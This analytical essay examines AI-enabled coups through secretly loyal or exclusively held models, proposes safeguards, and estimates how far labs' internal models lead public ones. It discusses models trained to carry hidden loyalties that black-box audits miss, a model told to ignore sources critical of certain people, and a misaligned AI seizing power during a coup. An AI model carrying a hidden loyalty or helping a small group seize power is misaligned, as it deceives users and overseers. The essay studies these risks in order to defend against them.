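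- **Exclusive access:** a few people can use AI for hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design that nobody else can match.

Loyal AI is most dangerous once governments and armies depend on AI systems. Exclusive access could matter earlier, because the people who have it can use the model themselves.

Some early evidence supports the loyalty risks. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers, fail to detect. The paper also describes a public frontier model that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some political questions. Stix and colleagues cite another case, in which Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was for a time instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump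 spread misinformation. These cases show that a model can favour particular people without its users knowing, though they are far from a coup. They were discovered in products that huge numbers of people could examine, whereas far fewer people check an internal model's answers.

### From exclusive access to power

Forethought's argument about exclusive access begins with one lab getting and staying ahead. The cost of developing a frontier model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, which pushes out smaller competitors. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. Most importantly, a lab whose AI can do AI research might improve its models much faster than its rivals.

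*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why a small lead could grow even if every lab follows the same path. Suppose two labs are six months apart. If the amount of work their AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI can do about 1.4 times as much as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, the leader's AI can do four times as much, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. The leader could then use its temporary advantage to buy up scarce resources, such as minerals or sites for power stations, before others saw their value.

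The lab would next have to keep its best capabilities to itself. It could have good reasons, such as not wanting to sell the public a tool for designing weapons. It might also delay the release of less dangerous models by months.

Access could then narrow within the lab. In 2025 many employees could use the strongest models, partly because researchers needed them for their work. If AI took over that work, only a few executives might still have access. They could exempt themselves from restrictions on other staff and give their own projects more chips. Extra chips can be a large advantage even when everyone has the same model. The score of OpenAI's o1 on a difficult mathematics exam rose from about 20% to about 80% when it had more computing power.

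Finally, the people with access would have to turn that access into control of the country. They might hack the army's automated weapons, secretly build their own, or get far better political advice than their opponents. Davidson is more cautious about this step. Asked on AXRP whether a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, he answered that it was "a lot less clear". The most obvious plan would be to use the model's advice to get loyal AI systems into the government and army. A coup without those systems would depend on more speculative technology, such as automated factories that quickly produced an army of drones.

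The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones:

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A lab has a much stronger model than the public | Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for months before the public had anything similar, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published mathematics from unreleased models | Little |
| Its lead over other labs grows | AI already speeds up research at Anthropic | That one lab will leave the others far behind |
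| A few insiders have far more than their colleagues | Anthropic limited staff use of one model in November | That leaders will exempt themselves, or no longer need their researchers |
| Outsiders don't notice | California requires summaries of internal use, but nobody independent can verify them | That a very large advance could stay secret for long |
| The insiders take control of a country | Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system | That anyone could use such skills to defeat an army or a government |

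The last step is by far the most speculative, and the argument depends on it. Finding a flaw in a web browser is much easier than gaining lasting control of armed forces that expect attacks from foreign states.

### A company whose power nobody sees growing

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe a slower route that may start without any plan to seize power. A company's AI begins to improve itself through better software, which takes little new hardware, so outsiders see no extra data centres. The company can then use a huge AI workforce to enter almost any industry and outcompete firms that employ people. Regulators work too slowly to respond, and unions have little leverage over a company with few human workers.

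A government might come to rely on the company's AI for intelligence analysis or strategic advice, which would give the company influence over decisions that voters expect elected politicians to make. In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the next model. They first use it for ordinary company business, then gradually for their own ends, such as finding out how best to persuade or pressure particular people. Abuse inside a company normally requires help from staff and leaves a paper trail, but in this scenario the AI does the work that staff would otherwise do.

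A company might gain unchecked power without breaking the law. Forethought mentions a monopoly that "outgrows the state" by growing faster than the rest of the economy. Suppose a company produces 1% of a country's output and doubles in size every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After seven years it would produce more than half of the country's output.

In these scenarios, a company could hide its research much more easily than its economic power. If it took over one industry after another, its customers, competitors and tax authorities would notice, so secrecy would protect it mainly at the beginning. Governments would then have years to tax it, regulate it or break it up, though they might not act, especially if they depended on its AI by then.

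### Who might hold exclusive access

A company's leaders have exclusive access by default, since their lab built the model, but they have no army or public authority, so they would have to hide what they were doing. Davidson calls a company coup the more speculative kind because there are few precedents, mostly American fruit companies that helped overthrow governments in poor countries. He also sees technical obstacles, because someone might discover a model's hidden loyalty years later with a better test, and armies use hundreds of different systems and already check their suppliers' work for foreign interference.

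A head of state would have to pressure or take over a lab to get exclusive access, but they already command the armed forces and can do much of this openly. They can argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and opponents would have to defeat that argument in court or in the legislature. Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most checks on their power.

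A small group inside a company or government would need fewer people to agree, but it would have to deceive its own colleagues as well as everyone else. In a lab, the people best placed to do this would be those who shape a model's behaviour late in training, particularly if they could also influence the tests. In a government, it might be the officials who buy AI for the army. Stix and colleagues note that restricting a model to a few senior people makes leaks less likely but leaves hardly anyone to hold those people to account.

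### Rival labs, states and the law

One objection is that no lab is far enough ahead to gain unchecked power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, and open-weight developers are only months behind. If several groups have comparable AI, the others can use it to detect and resist a plot by any one of them.

Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous. It also lists reasons there might be more frontier labs in future: over twenty groups had trained very expensive models since 2020, DeepSeek had shown that a latecomer could catch up cheaply, thieves might spread stolen models, and higher profits would attract new companies. It considers them weaker than the pressures towards concentration. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that even two independent labs would provide much of the protection, because each could check the other's models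 for hidden loyalties. For example, an army could let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the power to switch it off.

Much therefore depends on how much progress speeds up once AI can do all of a lab's research. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after that point would bring as much progress as three years at the recent rate. In that case, a lab four months behind would be like a company with GPT-2 competing against ChatGPT. If progress speeds up much less, rivals will stay close enough to keep each other in check. Rival labs offer less protection against a head of state, who could pressure all of them at once.

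States also still control the police, the courts and the armed forces. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He says this is because weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and because armies buy from several companies. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could end up designing most of the equipment, but neither has happened. When the US government wanted Anthropic's strongest models off the market in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew them. For now, a government taking control of a lab looks like a more realistic danger than the reverse.

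A model can write a brilliant plan, but that doesn't give it the authority to sign a law or give orders to a regiment. Davidson himself uses this point to explain why a president's opponents couldn't simply fight back with their own AI. They could get excellent advice, but the government would still decide which software ran its robots. A company attempting a coup would face the same obstacle, since it would have to gain authority by hacking, deceiving its customers or making officials depend on it.

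### Staff who talk and AI that may not obey

Employees are another check. Davidson thinks that if a lab told its staff about a coup and asked them to keep quiet, the plan would soon leak. Recent events support him, since people told Axios about the labs' internal debates in November, which were far less shocking than a coup.

Forethought replies that this check works only while leaders need their staff. If AI did the research, a chief executive could tell it to make the next models secretly loyal without any employee knowing. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, so the check still holds there. But the check could weaken well before a lab dismissed anyone, if people stopped reading most of the code their AI wrote.

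Plotters would also have to trust the AI. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that anyone who trained a model to hide its loyalty from outsiders should worry that it was hiding something from them too. Lab leaders already live comfortably, and even a one-in-20 chance of handing the world to a hostile AI might deter them. Davidson answered that a company might have good evidence that its model was safe. If it was already willing to sell the model widely, he said, adding a secret loyalty might not seem much riskier. He conceded that plotters would probably need to get their AI into the army faster than they otherwise would, so a company that took the danger seriously would hesitate.

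A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to rely on the AI without enough people to control it. This risk might deter some people from attempting a coup, but it makes any attempts that still happen more dangerous.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it partly by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher because either a company or the government might try. The number is mainly a sign of how seriously he takes the risk, which he ranks second in importance among the dangers of AI, after AI itself taking over.

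### Sharing access without giving it to everyone

The proposed remedies try to make sure that no single person or small group has a decisive capability to itself. This doesn't mean that everyone should have it. Forethought would set different rules for different capabilities:

| Capability | Who would have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
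| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then wider groups, with several parties monitoring use |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and public testing bodies |
| Strategy and persuasion | The public wherever possible, and otherwise the lab's board, many employees, all political parties and trusted foreign governments |

On this view, it can be right to restrict a dangerous model, but giving only one group access is the worst choice. Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to dozens of organisations that defend important software, is close to what Forethought advises on hacking. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible because a plot to disrupt particular targets would need fewer people. It also argues that Glasswing helped defenders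 prepare but left a few people at a private company to decide who could prepare.

Under the release-first rule, Patel would let the public version of a model refuse to do AI research. Forethought's advice would fill part of this gap by giving auditors and public testing bodies access to the full capability.

Besides giving several parties access, Forethought would have labs adopt rules against using AI to help with a coup, train their models to follow the law, and apply the same limits to chief executives as to other staff. Labs would log who uses the strongest models, for what and with how much computing power, and share the logs with trusted outsiders. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from several people. As a modest first step, Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior those employees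 are.

Hidden loyalties need separate checks because nobody will declare them. Forethought recommends dividing the work of training and testing among different teams and letting independent auditors examine the training data as well as the finished model. This access matters because some hidden loyalties already escape auditors who see only a model's answers. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee, who writes about the security of AI systems, calls secretly loyal AIs one of the most plausible paths to an AI-enabled coup but also a very tractable problem. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) adds that defenders have structural advantages.

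Governments would also have to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Legislators from all the major parties would receive information about the strongest models, so that a president's allies couldn't keep it to themselves.

The extra approvals these measures require slow down research, and it is hard to write a rule that stops an executive from making a model without safeguards but still lets safety researchers make one for their tests. Filan also worried about AI that follows the law too strictly. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, and some authoritarian states have laws that nobody should want a robot army to enforce. Davidson agreed that this was a problem and suggested that AI might have to use broader principles in a constitutional crisis, but those principles would give more influence to whoever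 wrote them.

A leader determined to seize power could also abolish the rules. Forethought accepts this, but replies that one side can't cancel a contract between a lab and the government on its own, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. It also argues for adopting the rules early, while nobody knows who would gain from not having them and even powerful people have reason to want protection from each other.

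The hardest choice is whether to merge the leading labs into one government project. A single project could be more secure against spies and would have no domestic rivals to race. But nobody outside it would have the expertise to inspect its models, and the army would depend on one supplier. Davidson thinks a carefully designed project could still be safer than the loosely supervised labs of 2025, but he would prefer several labs under strong regulation.

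## How large the gap is and whether it is growing

The importance of exclusive access depends on how far ahead insiders are. Between late February and late September 2026, the best model available to Anthropic's staff was on average about two months of progress ahead of the best one available to the public. Some delays in public access were much longer in 2023 and 2024. But AI now improves faster, so a shorter delay can leave the public just as far behind, or further.

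### Known delays

Labs rarely say when they finished a model or when employees began to use it, so only a few delays are known. Some start when pre-training ends, others when staff first use the model or when outsiders first hear of it.

| Model | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | End of pre-training, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | Outsiders hear of the project, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
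| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | Still unreleased in late August 2025 | More than a month, with a wait of months expected |
| Claude Mythos Preview, until its announcement | Wide staff use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement of access for partners, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, until the public had a similar model | Wide staff use, 24 February 2026 | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
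| Anthropic's Models 1 and 2 | Use by staff | No release planned | No end |

The seven-month delay for GPT-4 includes all of its post-training, when the model was still becoming usable. The delay would be shorter if measured from when employees could first do useful work with the model. The figure for o1 is even less certain. Buck and Anders count from November 2023 because Q*, the project that led to o1, existed by then. Q* may have started earlier, which would lengthen the delay, but an early research result may also have been far weaker than the model OpenAI released.

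Estimates of the delay between training a model and releasing it depend heavily on which dates are used. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic released one version in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and Amodei did not specify which he meant. The delay could therefore have been from two to nine months.

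A lab can also release its latest general-purpose model while holding back one that is better at a particular kind of work. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and planned to keep it internal for months longer. Google's engineers had a coding assistant that was trained on the company's own data and unavailable to outsiders.

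GPT-4's seven-month delay is counted from the end of pre-training, while the 15 weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are counted from wide staff use, so the two figures don't establish that the delay has halved. If Anthropic finished pre-training Mythos Preview two months before most employees got it, the comparable delay would be about five and a half months. Anthropic has not published the date pre-training ended.

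Average release delays also leave out models that never reach the public. If a lab released half its models after a month and kept the other half forever, its average delay would still be one month. Counting unreleased models doesn't solve this. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal xAI models. Many of them may have been experiments or variants of public models, so we can't infer much from the count about how far ahead xAI's staff were.

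An outside commentator estimated in September 2026 that the delay was two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a new base model. The 15 weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are slightly longer than the three-month upper estimate, which is unsurprising because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back on purpose.

Buck's guess of 2.5 months falls inside the range for new base models, but it covers everything useful that a safety researcher would learn by joining a lab. The lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer. He thinks the most important part is knowledge of how labs train models to behave safely and prevent misuse, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do.

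### Brinton's calculation

Measuring the gap directly requires scores for internal models as well as dates. METR published some of these scores in its November study of Anthropic, which charts public models and internal snapshots on Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. The chart places each internal snapshot at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the daily gap between internal and public capabilities. For example, if staff could use a model that scored 160 and the public's best model scored 155, the gap that day would be five points. He started in late February, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, and ended in late September with a snapshot called Model 4.

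The average gap was about five AECI points. It rises to 5.4 if the calculation accounts for the period when Fable was withdrawn, and another adjustment lowers it to 4.5.

Points become easier to interpret when converted into time. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. At that pace, five points take about nine weeks:

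5 ÷ 29 × 52 ≈ 9 weeks

Brinton's other two figures give eight and ten weeks, so his calculation fits the commentator's range of one to three months for new base models, even though one estimate is based on test scores and the other on release delays.

How much time a lead in points represents depends on how fast scores are rising. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the recent pace of 29 points a year implies an earlier pace of about 15. At that earlier pace, a five-point lead would have equaled nearly four months of progress.

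The average also hides large changes during the year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which customers could buy that spring, scored only 1.0 above it. Two later internal snapshots, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. dprkay converts that difference to about three weeks of progress and thinks the snapshots came from the same pre-trained models as their public counterparts. The 2026 evidence therefore looks more like one large gap in the spring followed by smaller ones than a steady increase.

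Model 4 may have reopened the gap. dprkay assumes it was a Mythos model because of its high score and timing. If it was an early version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, most employees had it about six weeks before the public got the corresponding Fable model. The model's identity is a guess, because METR's chart doesn't give the snapshot's commercial name.

### What the chart can't measure

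The uncertainty in the scores is large compared with the gap between them. Anthropic's 95% range for Mythos 5.1 was almost 11 points wide, more than twice Brinton's average gap. Anthropic calculates such ranges by fitting its index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. Two models' scores probably rise and fall together when the benchmarks change, so the difference between them may be more certain than either score, though the separate ranges don't show by how much.

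There are also few tests that are hard enough. When Anthropic introduced the index in April, most of the benchmarks in it were already below Mythos Preview's level. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR found these benchmarks increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score near the maximum.

Brinton's average covers more than 200 days, which makes it look more precise than it is. The daily gap changes only when a new model is added or an old one is removed, so the average depends on a few scores. An error in one of them affects weeks of results.

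Some of the chart's weaknesses probably make the gap look too small. A research team can use a model before most employees can. Filters can also send a customer's question about AI research to an older model, which a single score for the public model doesn't reflect.

A score also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model somebody can run. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. That figure is offhand, but even a much smaller advantage would let a lab do far more with the same model.

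The chart also covers only Anthropic. Brinton's figure can't show whether the gap is larger at OpenAI or Google.

### Turning a delay into a capability gap

If models improve steadily, the gap in points is the pace of progress multiplied by the delay:

gap = points gained per year × delay in years

The best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a three-month delay means a gap of 3.5 points. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, the same delay would mean a gap of about 6.7 points. To keep the gap at 3.5 points, the labs would have to shorten the delay to about seven weeks.

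If a public model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the same as ARC-AGI's, the index's scoring formula predicts that an internal model 3.5 index points ahead would score about 68%. A model 6.7 points ahead would score about 80%. Release dates alone would show a three-month delay in both cases.

However, Epoch AI's points and Anthropic's are not interchangeable. Anthropic says that only a few tests and models connect its internal scores to outside ones. The AECI's own pace of 29 points a year is therefore a better basis for converting Brinton's five points into time than Epoch AI's pace of 14.

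Multiplying 14 by 1.9 also mixes different groups of models, since Epoch AI's 14 points a year is the pace of the best models from all labs, while METR's 1.9 is an estimate for Anthropic alone. With models from every developer included, METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny, and a three-month delay would equal 4.9 points. Other reasonable choices in the analysis put Anthropic's pace at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times what it was before. Applied to Epoch AI's figure, that range would make a three-month gap equal to 3.9 to 10.2 points.

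nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, gives a reason to prefer the lower figures. The pace of the best models on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. They had a similar doubling in late 2025, which is visible even without internal models, and this let Anthropic catch up with OpenAI and take the lead.

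On this account, each company sped up once, at different times, but the best models overall did not speed up twice. The pace of 14 points a year already includes OpenAI's doubling, so multiplying it by Anthropic's 1.9 would count a second doubling that the industry as a whole may not have had. However, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This suggests that the best models overall may now be speeding up too.

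### Whether the gap is growing

The change in pace makes it possible to compare an old delay with a recent one. If the pace doubled to 14 points a year in 2024, it was about seven before. The table compares GPT-4's delay with the 105 days between wide staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, under different assumptions about progress in 2026:

| Case | Delay | Points gained per year | Gap in points |
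|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 months | 7 | 4.1 |
| Mythos Preview, if the pace has not risen since late 2024 | 105 days | 14 | 4.0 |
| Mythos Preview, if it has risen 1.4-fold | 105 days | 19.6 | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview, if it has risen 1.9-fold | 105 days | 26.6 | 7.7 |

If nostalgebraist is right, the capability gap was about the same in 2026 as it was for GPT-4, although the delay had halved. If the whole industry has sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, the gap was almost twice as large in 2026. The 2026 figures would also be somewhat higher if the delay were measured from the end of pre-training, as it is for GPT-4.

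This comparison has limits because models don't improve smoothly. Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, so its lead over public models was probably larger than a trend line would suggest. An ordinary update could give staff a much smaller lead, even if they had the update for just as long.

dprkay also suspects that METR's trend lines tell a stronger story than the data alone would. The error bars are wide enough that the apparent acceleration could be noise. dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the earlier pace only recently. If so, Brinton's five points would have been worth about 11 weeks during most of that period, and fewer towards its end.

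The incentives suggest that the gap will grow. AI Frontiers predicted in 2025, and Patel a year later, that labs would increasingly keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic's Models 1 and 2 and its November pause in general releases are consistent with this prediction. However, the company gave safety reasons for the pause, and all three leading labs released new models that month.

I think delays have become shorter since GPT-4, but the capability gap has probably not shrunk. The evidence that the gap has grown is weaker because it depends heavily on one unusually strong model and on how much of Anthropic's speed-up other labs share.

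### The figures only labs have

Outsiders can underestimate the pace of progress because they see only released models. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Including the internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and makes that argument much harder to defend. Public releases would therefore be a poor way to tell whether internal models are pulling further ahead.

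METR had far better information than the public, including, according to Mowshowitz, measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. But it still did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Published scores can also be hard to use. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* criticizes Anthropic for at first releasing its AECI results only as a plot, which meant the values had to be measured from the image.

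In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to follow that development. The measurements cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. They do not include the delay between a model's internal use and its public release, or the difference in capability between internal and public models.

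To measure how long the public waits for each model, outsiders would need to know when it finished pre-training and when a small team, most staff and the public could each first use it. To measure the difference in capability, they would need scores for the internal and public versions on the same tests, with the public version's filters switched on. The labs could supply most of this without revealing how they train their models, although publishing the scores before a launch would let rivals see how far ahead a lab was.

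## Whether early access speeds up the lab that has it

AI already speeds up research at the labs that build it, and METR thinks AI accounts for most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. Rival labs use AI too, so a lab's lead grows only if a model that its rivals can't use helps it more than their own models help them.

### How a model helps build its successor

Much AI research consists of testing changes to how a model learns. A researcher writes code for a change, trains a small model with it, looks for bugs, and compares the result with a model trained the old way. If the change still helps at a larger scale, it goes into the next big training run. An AI agent can write the code, run several versions overnight, and check the results. The team can then test more changes before the next run, so the next model is better or comes sooner.

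Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its models, though none can yet design and develop its own successor. OpenAI's agents are also improving at this work. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks they finished without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, according to *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also helped the company learn about pre-training.

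Faster coding shortens only part of a research project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: four to write code, four to wait for experiments to run, and two to decide what to try and interpret the results. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes seven weeks, and the team works at about 1.4 times its old pace. Even if coding took no time, the project would take six weeks. To double its pace, the team would also need AI to choose better experiments or find ways to run them on fewer chips.

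### When a faster lab pulls ahead

If every lab got the same new model on the same day and used it equally well, they would all speed up together. If their pace doubled, a lab that was three months of work ahead would still be ahead by the same amount of work, but its rivals could do that work in six weeks. AI that every lab has can therefore make a lead easier to close.

Early access widens a lab's lead only if its internal model is better at research than any model its rivals can use, including their own unreleased ones. The time saved must also lead to a better model, rather than to more experiments waiting for chips, and rivals must be slow to learn what the lab discovers. Evidence that AI speeds up one lab is evidence for only some of these conditions.

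### What METR did at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. Besides benchmark scores and forecasts, they studied the computing power used in training, staff numbers, employee surveys, records of how staff used AI, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

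METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny, which describes these arrangements, adds that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

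Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. If Anthropic is right that this information could speed up other developers, its lead depends partly on knowledge they lack.

The missing evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together. Details about bottlenecks would still have been especially useful, because they bear on whether a better model keeps speeding up research or soon runs into other limits.

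### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
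| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in almost two. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerns well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers, and METR is unsure how closely scores on them follow ability in messier work.

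The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

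It is less certain how progress accelerated than that it did. METR's chart does not fit well with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but dprkay finds that it fits a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if Mythos Preview was an unusually strong model and Anthropic then worked faster by using it internally. A jump alone would mean that Anthropic had a better model, but would not show that it could build the next one any faster.

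### How much of this is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. On that reading, AI makes the company about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

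METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. But it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" in AI's ability to contribute independently to the most important parts of training, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions there without people.

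nostalgebraist doubts that AI is the main cause, because nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, when agents weren't good enough to help much with research. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning may explain both.

Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. On the fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, progress continued at the same rate. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. The acceleration may therefore have been strongest on the kinds of tasks that labs trained for. This is good evidence that a lab can speed up without help from AI systems that do research, but it doesn't show what caused Anthropic's speed-up a year later.

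METR's 80% also includes help from models that customers could buy. Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, about four months before most of its staff could use Mythos Preview, so exclusive access to that model can't explain the first few months. Even later, staff would have got much of the same help from the best public model. Early access must therefore have contributed less than AI as a whole, perhaps much less.

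### What the 1.4 figure means for the lead

The acceleration METR measured fell from 1.9 times for Anthropic's models to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Each figure compares a group with its own past, so the difference doesn't establish that Anthropic is pulling away from everyone else. If Anthropic went from 7 points a year to 13.3 (1.9 times as fast) while its rivals went from 10 to 14 (1.4 times as fast), Anthropic would have sped up more but still be improving more slowly. The 1.4 figure also includes Anthropic's own models, so it isn't an exact measure of how much the others sped up.

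According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the difference, with opposite implications for Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise that followed. In that case, Anthropic sped up by a factor of less than 1.9, and part of its apparent gain on rivals is measurement error. Alternatively, competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then overstate their models' abilities, and Anthropic's lead in real work could be larger than the index suggests.

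According to nostalgebraist, the industry's baseline already included OpenAI's earlier speed-up, so Anthropic was mostly catching up. But nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI, because it was already improving slightly faster before each company's speed-up. If that continues, Anthropic's lead will grow regardless of what caused the acceleration.

The lead among AI labs has often changed hands. On Epoch AI's index, Google took the lead from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. Google's staff presumably had Gemini 3 Pro before anyone else, but Google still lost the lead in less than a month. Those models were much less useful for research than the ones labs had a year later, so this is weak evidence about how much early access helps now.

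### OpenAI's pre-training record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text at the end of pre-training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to use this measure as part of shared safety standards.

The measure is called pre-training loss, or log-perplexity. OpenAI gives each base model text it hasn't trained on, taken from the company's own code, and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is then

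loss = −(average of the logarithms of those probabilities)

A lower loss is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a loss of zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.732 means about 48%.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that an unreleased model has reached 0.732. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

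Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the calculation, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the old one.

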